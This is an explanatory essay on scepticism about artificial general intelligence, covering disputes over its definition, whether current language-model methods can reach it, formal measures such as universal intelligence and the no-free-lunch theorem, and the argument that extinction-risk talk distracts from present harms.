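# Scepticism about artificial general intelligence, and the dispute over distant risks and present harms

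## What is claimed, and the terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Building one is the stated aim of several large AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has called it the company's founding goal, according to Science Friday's *What Is AGI*. Researchers disagree about what would count: an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) collected meanings that run from software as good as a person at almost any single cognitive task to a machine smarter than the smartest human. They also disagree about whether today's techniques lead there, and about how much public worry the prospect deserves. Sceptics commonly make three claims:

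1. The definition claim: nobody has defined AGI well enough for a forecast of its arrival to mean anything definite.
2. The reachability claim: current methods of building AI cannot produce AGI.
3. The distraction argument: attention to existential risk from AI reduces the attention or resources that go to present harms.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are those people attribute to AI systems already in use, mainly bias, misinformation and harm to workers.

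The claims often appear together. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, dismisses AGI as a scientifically meaningless description of human intelligence, credits AI's real successes to models that do one thing very well, and reports that many long-standing critics see the extinction story as a distraction. Its remark about narrow models is not a claim about whether AGI can be reached, though a reader could easily take it for one. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* objects instead to people who use the promise of AGI as a reason to neglect the present, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who suggested that AGI would solve climate change and that nobody need worry about AI's emissions. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that an air of inevitability gives governments an excuse not to act. These criticisms are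 aimed at hopes for AGI as much as at fears of it, and evidence that one of these distracts people would tell us little about whether the other does.

### Why one claim does not bring the others with it

Some people hold one of these views and reject another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He had also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These positions are consistent, because a system can be dangerous whether or not people agree on what to call it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, makes a similar point from the sceptical side. It gives little credence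 to talk of machines acting on their own motives, but says that software with no autonomy could still do terrible damage.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called AI a superhuman researcher in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He said that of course people should worry about an apocalypse, but complained that this worry leaves no room for anything else. He wanted people to discuss jobs, and how to steer companies towards AI that assists workers and away from AI that replaces them.

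In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says that machines are not superintelligent now but presumably will be eventually. He finds the published extinction scenarios unconvincing, and he blames a decade of such talk for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Yet he praises one of the books he criticises, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a call to take AI risk seriously. A person can think a danger is distant and still want to prepare for it, especially if preparing might take decades.

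The sceptics' claims are only partly independent of one another. If AGI has no definite meaning, neither does the claim that current methods cannot reach it, so a sceptic who wants to assert both has to say which abilities are out of reach. The claim about reachability also affects how much the distraction argument matters. Even if attention to extinction draws effort away from bias in hiring software, whether that is a bad trade depends partly on how likely the extinction scenario is.

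### What "current methods" covers

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Such a network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them or more. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

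Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. A training program runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token that actually occurs at position $t$. If the network gave that token a probability of one half, the position adds about 0.69 to the total; if it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the position adds about 4.6. To generate text, software picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

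Much of the dispute is over whether an objective as simple as predicting text can produce general ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports the argument of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that it can. He argues that predicting text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that human minds do not work this way, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

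Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and changes the same parameters with a different signal. The model generates a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a scoring procedure gives it a reward $r(x,y)$, and training raises the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The reward may come from a second model fitted to people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests. Pretraining favours output that matches existing text, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a solution nobody has written down. So the argument that an imitator cannot surpass what it imitates applies to pretraining, but needs a further step before it applies to reinforcement learning.

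Neither extended reasoning nor tool use has to change the model's parameters while the system is running. In extended reasoning, the model generates a long series of intermediate steps before its answer, which uses more computation on a hard problem. Reinforcement learning can make those steps more useful. With tools, the model's output includes a request, such as to run code or search the web. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues.

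The software that does this is part of the harness, meaning everything around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test or job. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, of 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests.

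"Current methods" means large neural networks that developers pretrain on data, train further by reinforcement learning, and run with extended reasoning and tools. Scaling means improving such a system by adding computation, data or parameters without changing its basic design. The boundary between current and new methods is unclear. *AI in early 2026* (Kinas, 2026) lists several research areas, including test-time compute (extra computation while a system is answering, which includes extended reasoning), continual learning (learning that goes on after initial training) and world models (representations of how an environment behaves). Test-time compute is already standard. If continual learning became standard too, it would be unclear whether to count it as a current method or as what sceptics had said was missing.

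The same problem affects old predictions. At its release in November 2022, ChatGPT was a pretrained model further trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences, and it had no tools. Researchers already knew that prompting a model for intermediate steps improved its answers, but OpenAI did not release o1, its first model trained to reason at length, until September 2024. Suppose a sceptic wrote in 2022 that LLMs would never do reliable arithmetic. A 2026 system that passes the sums to a calculator program refutes this if the sceptic meant the products that AI companies would be able to build, but not if the sceptic meant the network alone. This ambiguity lets a sceptic say that the prediction was only about the network, and lets an enthusiast count every later invention as more of the same technology.

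### From Dartmouth to the autumn of 2026

The ambition to build a machine with general intelligence is as old as the field. The mathematician John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes the meeting proposal's conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the essay in Prospect, some early researchers expected machines to have human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, and considered chess a good sign of such powers. A computer did not defeat the world chess champion until 1997, and that machine was built specifically to play chess.

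The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked artificial intelligence research early, in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that skilled people mostly do not follow rules. They rely on their bodies, habit and a sense of what matters in a situation, and anyone who tries to write that sense down as rules will need further rules for when the first ones apply. His target was programs that manipulated explicit symbols, the dominant approach of the time. LLMs are networks that extract patterns from data, so his argument needs some revision before it applies to them.

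By the 1990s, thinking machines had become an embarrassing subject. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI, told Musser that anyone who talked about building them risked being thought a nutcase. The term spread in the 2000s, largely as a contrast with "narrow" AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 description of narrow AI as systems that perform particular functions that once required human intelligence. Worry about the consequences also grew. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) remembers the people who expected AI to wipe out humanity as a small, vocal group in the mid-2010s, with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as its figurehead.

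Two research communities took shape around these concerns. AI safety has historically centred on failures of advanced systems, and AI ethics on fairness, accountability and harms in use. They disagreed publicly in 2023. Microsoft researchers presented OpenAI's GPT-4 as a nascent form of AGI, and Columbia Engineering's *What's AGI and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical* records other computer scientists' doubts about using such words for machines at all. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) describes. Several prominent AI ethics researchers replied that the letter focused on imagined futures and neglected harms that companies were already causing. The statement on extinction that Altman signed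 came out in May. Melanie Mitchell's *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), in *Science*, reported that the field was still arguing over whether AGI meant anything coherent.

Both halves of the argument returned within about a week in September 2026. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Within days Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent.

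In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, produced with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Elon Musk said that superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV reported the exchange in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

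### Three strengths of "unreachable"

LeCun's reply by itself shows only that machines have not reached AGI yet. The same is true of a remark by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The reachability claim is about what can or will happen, and people make it in forms of very different strength.

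The strongest form of scepticism about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the claim that no computer of any design could have general intelligence, perhaps because thought depends on something that computation cannot reproduce. This contradicts the Dartmouth conjecture. If the claim were true, no method of building AGI on a computer would work. One agreed example of AGI running on a computer would refute it.

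A more modest version is that current methods cannot produce AGI, though others might. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, suggests something similar when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. He says it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn much better. His objection is about efficiency, and it needs a further premise to show that current methods cannot produce AGI, since an inefficient method may still succeed if someone pays for enough computation.

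The weakest version is only that AGI is unlikely soon. It neither implies nor follows from the claim that current methods cannot lead to AGI. Even if LLMs have some permanent limitation, somebody might invent a better method next year. And a forecaster who does not expect AGI until 2060 could believe that current methods would work in principle but will be delayed by a lack of money, electricity or data.

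### What each kind of evidence can bear on

The definition claim rests mainly on conceptual argument, and experiments will do little to settle it. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, argue that competing definitions of AI reflect philosophical presuppositions more than disagreement over evidence, and the same may well be true of definitions of AGI. Test results bear on the definition claim indirectly, through construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A near-perfect score on a puzzle benchmark is evidence of general intelligence only to the extent that the benchmark measures it.

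Mathematical proofs can support either claim of impossibility, to the extent that their assumptions fit real systems. Controlled experiments mainly help to assess the claim about current methods. They can test generalisation (performance on cases unlike those in training) by changing one feature of a problem and checking whether the answers are still correct. A failure is evidence about the models tested, and it supports a claim about the whole approach only if it persists as the models change.

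Deployed systems can disprove a prediction that some task was impossible by performing it, but their failures cannot prove that a task is impossible. Trends in their performance are also evidence about the claim that AGI is "unlikely soon". One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Expert surveys are also evidence about timing, but they measure opinion, and their answers are only as clear as the definition of AGI in the question.

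The distraction argument needs evidence from counts of news coverage, records of grants and laws, and experiments on what people worry about after reading a warning of extinction. This evidence has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Data showing that biased software or bad working conditions do serious damage establish that those problems deserve attention, but not that talk of extinction took any attention away from them.

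## Arguments that general intelligence cannot be defined well enough to forecast

Some researchers refuse to give a "timeline", which IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains is the field's term for a forecast of when AGI will arrive. *What is Intelligence?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, collects several refusals. Pat Hayes, a past president of the professional association AAAI, said he could not answer because he did not accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion. Alan Bundy, another AI scientist, said the concept was not well formed. More recently, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch that AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *DeepMind's 145-page paper on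 AGI safety may not convince skeptics*.

The claim that general intelligence cannot be defined well enough to forecast can rest on four different arguments. People differ in their abilities, so "human-level" may have no fixed meaning. No system can do well at every conceivable problem. Human intelligence may be specialised, which would make it a poor model of generality. Calling a system generally intelligent may also express a judgement about which abilities matter, and no measurement could settle that judgement.

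### Human-level compared with whom, and at what?

People vary enormously in how well they do any given task. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay whose author thinks AGI matters a great deal, calls this a core problem with the idea of "human level" AI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, divides the problem into three hidden choices: which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions. The humans might be average adults, professionals in each field, or the best person alive at each task. No actual person meets either of the last two standards. The conditions include how long the person gets, whether they may use a calculator or a search engine, and how much money the system may spend on computation.

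Even if everyone agreed on the person and the conditions, they would still have to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a test has a text part and a physical part, each marked out of 100. A system scores 90 on the text part and 20 on the physical part, while a person scores 60 on both.

| Weight on text | Weight on physical tasks | System | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 76 | 60 |
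| 57% | 43% | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 50% | 55 | 60 |

If text has weight $w$ and physical tasks have the rest, the system's total is $90w + 20(1-w)$, which equals the person's 60 when $w = 4/7$, or about 57 per cent. The system outscores the person only when text has more weight than that. The two sides could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system had reached human level. Someone who thinks AGI concerns only intellectual work would give physical tasks no weight and put the system far ahead.

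The weights matter less as the system's scores become more even. If its physical score rose to 50, it would lead under any weighting that gave text more than 25 per cent, and if that score rose above 60, it would lead under every weighting. A forecaster who does not want to choose weights can therefore forecast the date on which a system beats the person on every listed task. That date will probably be much later, and it still depends on which tasks are listed, but it does not depend on the weights.

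More generally, a forecast needs only a resolution rule, meaning a statement of what observation would make it true. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) offers four candidates, in what its author takes to be increasing order of difficulty:

- A program fools half the judges into thinking it human during a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and images.
- A robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee.
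- A robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.
- Programs become able to do economically important jobs. This is the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research.

Two people who disagree about the meaning of intelligence could bet on any of these once they had settled details such as which university or which jobs. The objection that AGI forecasts are meaningless therefore doesn't apply to a forecast with a definite resolution rule. But the rule may measure the wrong thing. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Anyone who had used chess as the resolution rule would have had to declare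 in the 1990s that AGI had arrived. MIRI's author adds that in the 1960s he might have accepted a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, without imagining that Google would first map almost every road in the country in detail.

A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft uses an even more definite rule, counting AGI as achieved only when OpenAI develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of a questionable definition. Company accounts would probably show whether the threshold had been met, but the profits might come from a good advertising business, and a highly capable system might fail the test because nobody could sell it. A resolution rule therefore removes the vagueness but leaves open whether the test measures general intelligence,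 which is a question of construct validity. It also ties the forecast to the rule's exact wording, and in surveys small changes of wording can move the expected date a long way.

### Useful concepts that started vague

MIRI's other reply is that people often do good work with a concept long before they can define it. Its *What is Intelligence?* gives the example of number. Mathematicians worked with numbers for thousands of years before axiomatic set theory gave them a proper modern definition in the twentieth century. Its engineering example is the self-driving car, a phrase people have used since the 1930s. The phrase could have covered a car that followed a buried cable, a car that steered itself for 98.2 per cent of a drive across the United States in 1995, or the winners of a 2007 race through a mock city. Engineers did not need to decide which of these was the first real self-driving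 car. They could measure progress by accident rates and the share of a trip a car could manage unaided.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody should discuss or research AGI before defining it, but a weaker defence of forecasting. Suppose somebody in 2013 predicted self-driving cars by the end of 2020. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, but no car could drive itself everywhere a person could. Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as self-driving, a detail the engineers could ignore. MIRI seems to accept this, since the same essay says the term is useless if it carries no information, and its author went on to propose the four tests.

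### No system is good at every problem

Perhaps a definition could avoid human beings altogether and call a system general if it does well at all problems. The usual objection is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They considered algorithms that search for a good input to an unknown function $f$. There are finitely many possible inputs and finitely many possible values. The algorithm tries one input at a time, never repeats itself, and sees the value of $f$ at each input it tries. Let $d^y_m$ be the list of values it has seen after $m$ tries. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

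$$\sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible function. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found must therefore come out the same on average for both. An ingenious algorithm does no better, over all functions, than one that tries inputs at random.

The same thing happens with prediction. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits. Two learners see the first two digits of a string and guess the third. One guesses that it will repeat the second digit, and the other guesses that it will differ. Any first two digits are followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another, so each learner is right for exactly four of the eight strings, and no other rule can do better.

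Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses this result to argue that "general learning" means nothing until somebody specifies the problems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use it to rule out any definition of AGI that covers everything computable.

The standard reply is that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible function, and nearly all of those functions are noise. Fewer than one in 500 long binary strings can be produced by a program even ten bits shorter than the string. The world people live in is much more regular. Day follows night, for example, and dropped objects fall. If strings like 000 and 111 turn up more often than strings like 001, a learner that expects repetition does better. The theorem also applies to brains, yet people learn medicine, plumbing and chess, so it does not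 rule out a machine that can learn everything people learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues also give a second version of the argument that does not depend on the equal weights. A system has finite energy, and if it divides that energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. But this assumes that each task has to be learned separately. There are infinitely many addition sums, and a child who learns one procedure can do any of them that time and paper allow. How far a general system would fall behind specialists therefore depends on how much different tasks have in common, which experiments would have to measure.

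Part of the sceptic's objection still stands if the defender of AGI replies that only structured problems count, or only problems that people face, because defining "general" then requires a description of those problems. Majumdar says that this restriction provides all the substantive content of the definition. That is too strong, since the breadth of the chosen class of problems also matters, but a forecast that doesn't specify the class is incomplete.

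### A formula that chooses the weights

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to describe that class exactly, with no reference to human beings. Informally, they say that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, done and earned so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
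- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess against a particular opponent could be one.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on some fixed universal computer, the reference machine.
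- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is using it, since a more complicated polynomial fits the same numbers but gives 58 next. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that all agents score the same on this measure.

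Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because the measure gives chess little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input. If one could, somebody could use it to write a short program that searched through strings until it found one whose complexity was above a million bits, and printed it. But that short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A researcher can keep finding shorter programs for an environment, but in general cannot know that none shorter exists. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition.

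The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. However, $K$ is in the exponent, so a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Suppose that two agents differ only in environments X and Y. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, and agent B earns the reverse. On the first machine X takes 3 bits and Y takes 5, so these environments contribute

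$$A: \tfrac{0.9}{8} + \tfrac{0.1}{32} \approx 0.116 \qquad B: \tfrac{0.1}{8} + \tfrac{0.9}{32} \approx 0.041$$

On a second machine, the single digit 0 runs Y, and every program from the first machine works with an extra 1 in front. X now takes 4 bits and Y takes 1. Agent A scores about 0.106 and agent B about 0.456, so their order has reversed.

Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved a much more general result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the highest score any agent can achieve. A defender can plausibly answer that such machines are contrived, but the formula contains no test for that, so someone still has to choose the weights by judging which machines, or programming languages, are reasonable.

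### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

Majumdar tries to turn this dependence into a theorem about every possible definition of AGI. On his account, an agent $A$ has general intelligence only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution $D$ over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The distribution does the job of the 80/20 weights. The agent must meet nine conditions, of which the simplest is breadth:

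$$P_{\tau \sim D}\big(\text{score of } A \text{ on } \tau \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from $D$, $\theta$ is the pass mark and $\delta$ is the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Majumdar claims to prove that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another, and that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can stop it from qualifying. He also claims to prove that no agent can be robust to unrestricted changes in its tasks, and that no program can correctly certify which agents qualify. He concludes that AGI timelines are category errors unless they specify the tasks.

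An agent's status does depend on $D$ under Majumdar's definition, because he wrote $D$ into it. His proof compares a distribution containing a single task the agent can do with one containing a single task it cannot do. This does not show that every agent's status changes with the distribution. Another theorem in the same paper shows that, with a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. An agent that passes every task therefore satisfies the breadth condition whatever the weights, as the system in the earlier example does once its physical score exceeds 60. Majumdar sets such worst-case standards aside because adding one hostile task can ruin them. That is a sensible reason to prefer averages, but it does not make the stricter standard incoherent.

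The claim about arbitrarily small changes does not follow from his theorem, which covers only changes larger than $\delta$. If the definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks and an agent fails on 1 per cent, the agent keeps its status until more than 4 per cent of the probability moves onto tasks it fails. Only an agent that barely passes can lose its status through a tiny change. The proof about robustness has a similar gap. It treats any failure as a violation, so it works only if $\delta$ is zero, and almost nothing in engineering would count as robust by that standard.

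Majumdar bases the claim about certification on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for all other programs, whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem depends on the possibility that an arbitrary program may run forever. Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget, so an examiner with a finite list of finite tasks could run them and count the passes. An infinite list might still make exact certification impossible, but that would need a separate proof. Even without a method that works for every agent, somebody could still prove something about a particular agent or estimate its failure rate from a sample.

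The nine conditions are also open to question. One of them is that the agent's average score must rise by a fixed amount when it has access to tools. An agent that already got full marks without tools could not meet this condition, so it would not count as an AGI. After these corrections, the remaining demand is that anyone who forecasts AGI should name the tasks, the pass mark and the resources, and a forecaster can do that.

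### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, objects to the word "general". The paper argues that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and that people overlook their limitations elsewhere because they cannot perceive them. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player ever, but ordinary computers now play far better. The paper concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. Some animals can also navigate by echo, which humans cannot do well.

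The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also doubts that intelligence is a single general quantity. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), she describes a trade-off between exploring widely, which children do well, and pursuing a known goal efficiently, which adults do better. Legg and Hutter had written that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long the agent has to learn.

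In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis argued that a brain, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

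Neither LeCun's nor Hassabis's sense of "general" is much use for comparing real systems. Nothing finite is general in LeCun's sense, while even a laptop is general in Hassabis's, since with unlimited memory it could run any program, including one that learns. The ordinary sense lies between them. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Kasparov is more flexible than Deep Blue, even though there are things he cannot do, such as navigate by echo.

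Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They reply that the word sets the goal of a whole field, and that a goal modelled on people is too narrow. This is a reasonable argument about what to build, but it does little to weaken a forecast, because a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do would have the same effects on the world whether or not human intelligence was called general.

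Their proposal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, which is close to the definition François Chollet proposed in 2019. But learning speed can only be measured on particular tasks, and someone has to choose them. They say they have not defined usefulness precisely and leave that to other work. Their replacement therefore has the same problem of how to weight tasks as the term they want to drop.

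### The values in the definition, and the six traps

If someone has to choose the weights, their choice may reflect what they think is worth doing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues base much of their argument on this point. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

They call the first the Illusion of Consensus, in which people who use the same word seem to share a goal and so don't notice that they disagree about it. They do not object to contested terms as such. Privacy and fairness are contested too, but researchers in those fields have learned to discuss the disagreement openly.

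The trap most relevant to forecasting is "Supercharging Bad Science". A researcher who has not said what result would count against a claim of general ability can interpret almost any good result as support for it. According to the paper, AI studies often present exploratory work, which looks for patterns, as if it had tested a hypothesis stated in advance, and a vague goal makes this easier.

Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice about values as purely technical, and the paper's example is universal intelligence. The criticism is partly fair. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, so curing a disease counts for more than solving a trivial puzzle only if it has a shorter description. Few people would choose a machine on that basis. A footnote in MIRI's essay suggests weighting environments by human concerns instead, for instance by giving science more weight than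 abstract art, which would make the value judgement explicit.

In the Goal Lottery, a goal is adopted through luck or money even though its merits do not justify it. The paper's examples include OpenAI's definition of AGI by "economically valuable work" and the pursuit of top benchmark scores. Generality Debt means relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on cases absent from training. Normalized Exclusion means leaving affected communities, other academic disciplines and researchers without large computers out of decisions about what to build. One of the paper's examples is the reported $100 billion threshold, which two companies agreed between themselves.

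These last three traps concern what researchers ought to pursue. A goal that a few rich companies chose for bad reasons might still be precise, and they might still reach it. The paper also relies mainly on argument and examples for its claim that talk of AGI makes the traps worse. It does not compare AGI research with similar research that lacks such a goal, so it is hard to say how much dropping the term would help.

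The authors concede that they cannot rule out the alternative of keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. But they prefer many specific goals to a single unifying one, and they think the cultural associations of "intelligence" would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it.

Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy, which people use both to describe a thing and to praise it. Competent people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the word applies. He tested the claim that current systems are already AGI against several published definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. He did all the scoring himself and says that others need to repeat it. If he is right, better systems will not by themselves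 end the argument over whether AGI has arrived, and a forecast that does not define the term may never be settled.

### Specific abilities and specific dangers

Even if the threshold for general intelligence is vague, people can still measure and predict some of what happens near it. Engineers can measure a river and predict which houses it will reach, though nobody can say exactly how high the water must rise before a flood becomes serious. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) make a related point in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They set aside whether a machine thinks, arguing that what it can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects. People do not need to agree on a definition of intelligence to test whether a system can break into a company's network without help, or do a bookkeeper's job for less than the bookkeeper's wage.

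The same is true of fairness, one of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' own examples. An auditor can check whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men even though philosophers disagree about what fairness is. Aguilera Briones, who thinks the definition of AGI urgently needs attention, makes an exception for research on how systems behave and what risks they pose, because that research does not depend on the label. But the definition matters when a contract or law uses the word "AGI" to decide when a right ends or a duty begins. The parties then need to agree on a test before the system arrives, because afterwards each will know which definition favours it.

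## What happens when a definition is turned into a test

### OpenAI's economic definition and the contract clause

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract of this kind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but gives no way to measure "most". It could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and a system that did all office work and no physical work might pass on one measure and fail on another. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether a system meets the definition. When Aguilera Briones compared families of definitions, he left the economic one undecided because he lacked evidence of how much labour AI systems had replaced.

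Microsoft's licence originally covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. The reported profit threshold of $100 billion would have given the board a numerical test. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one.

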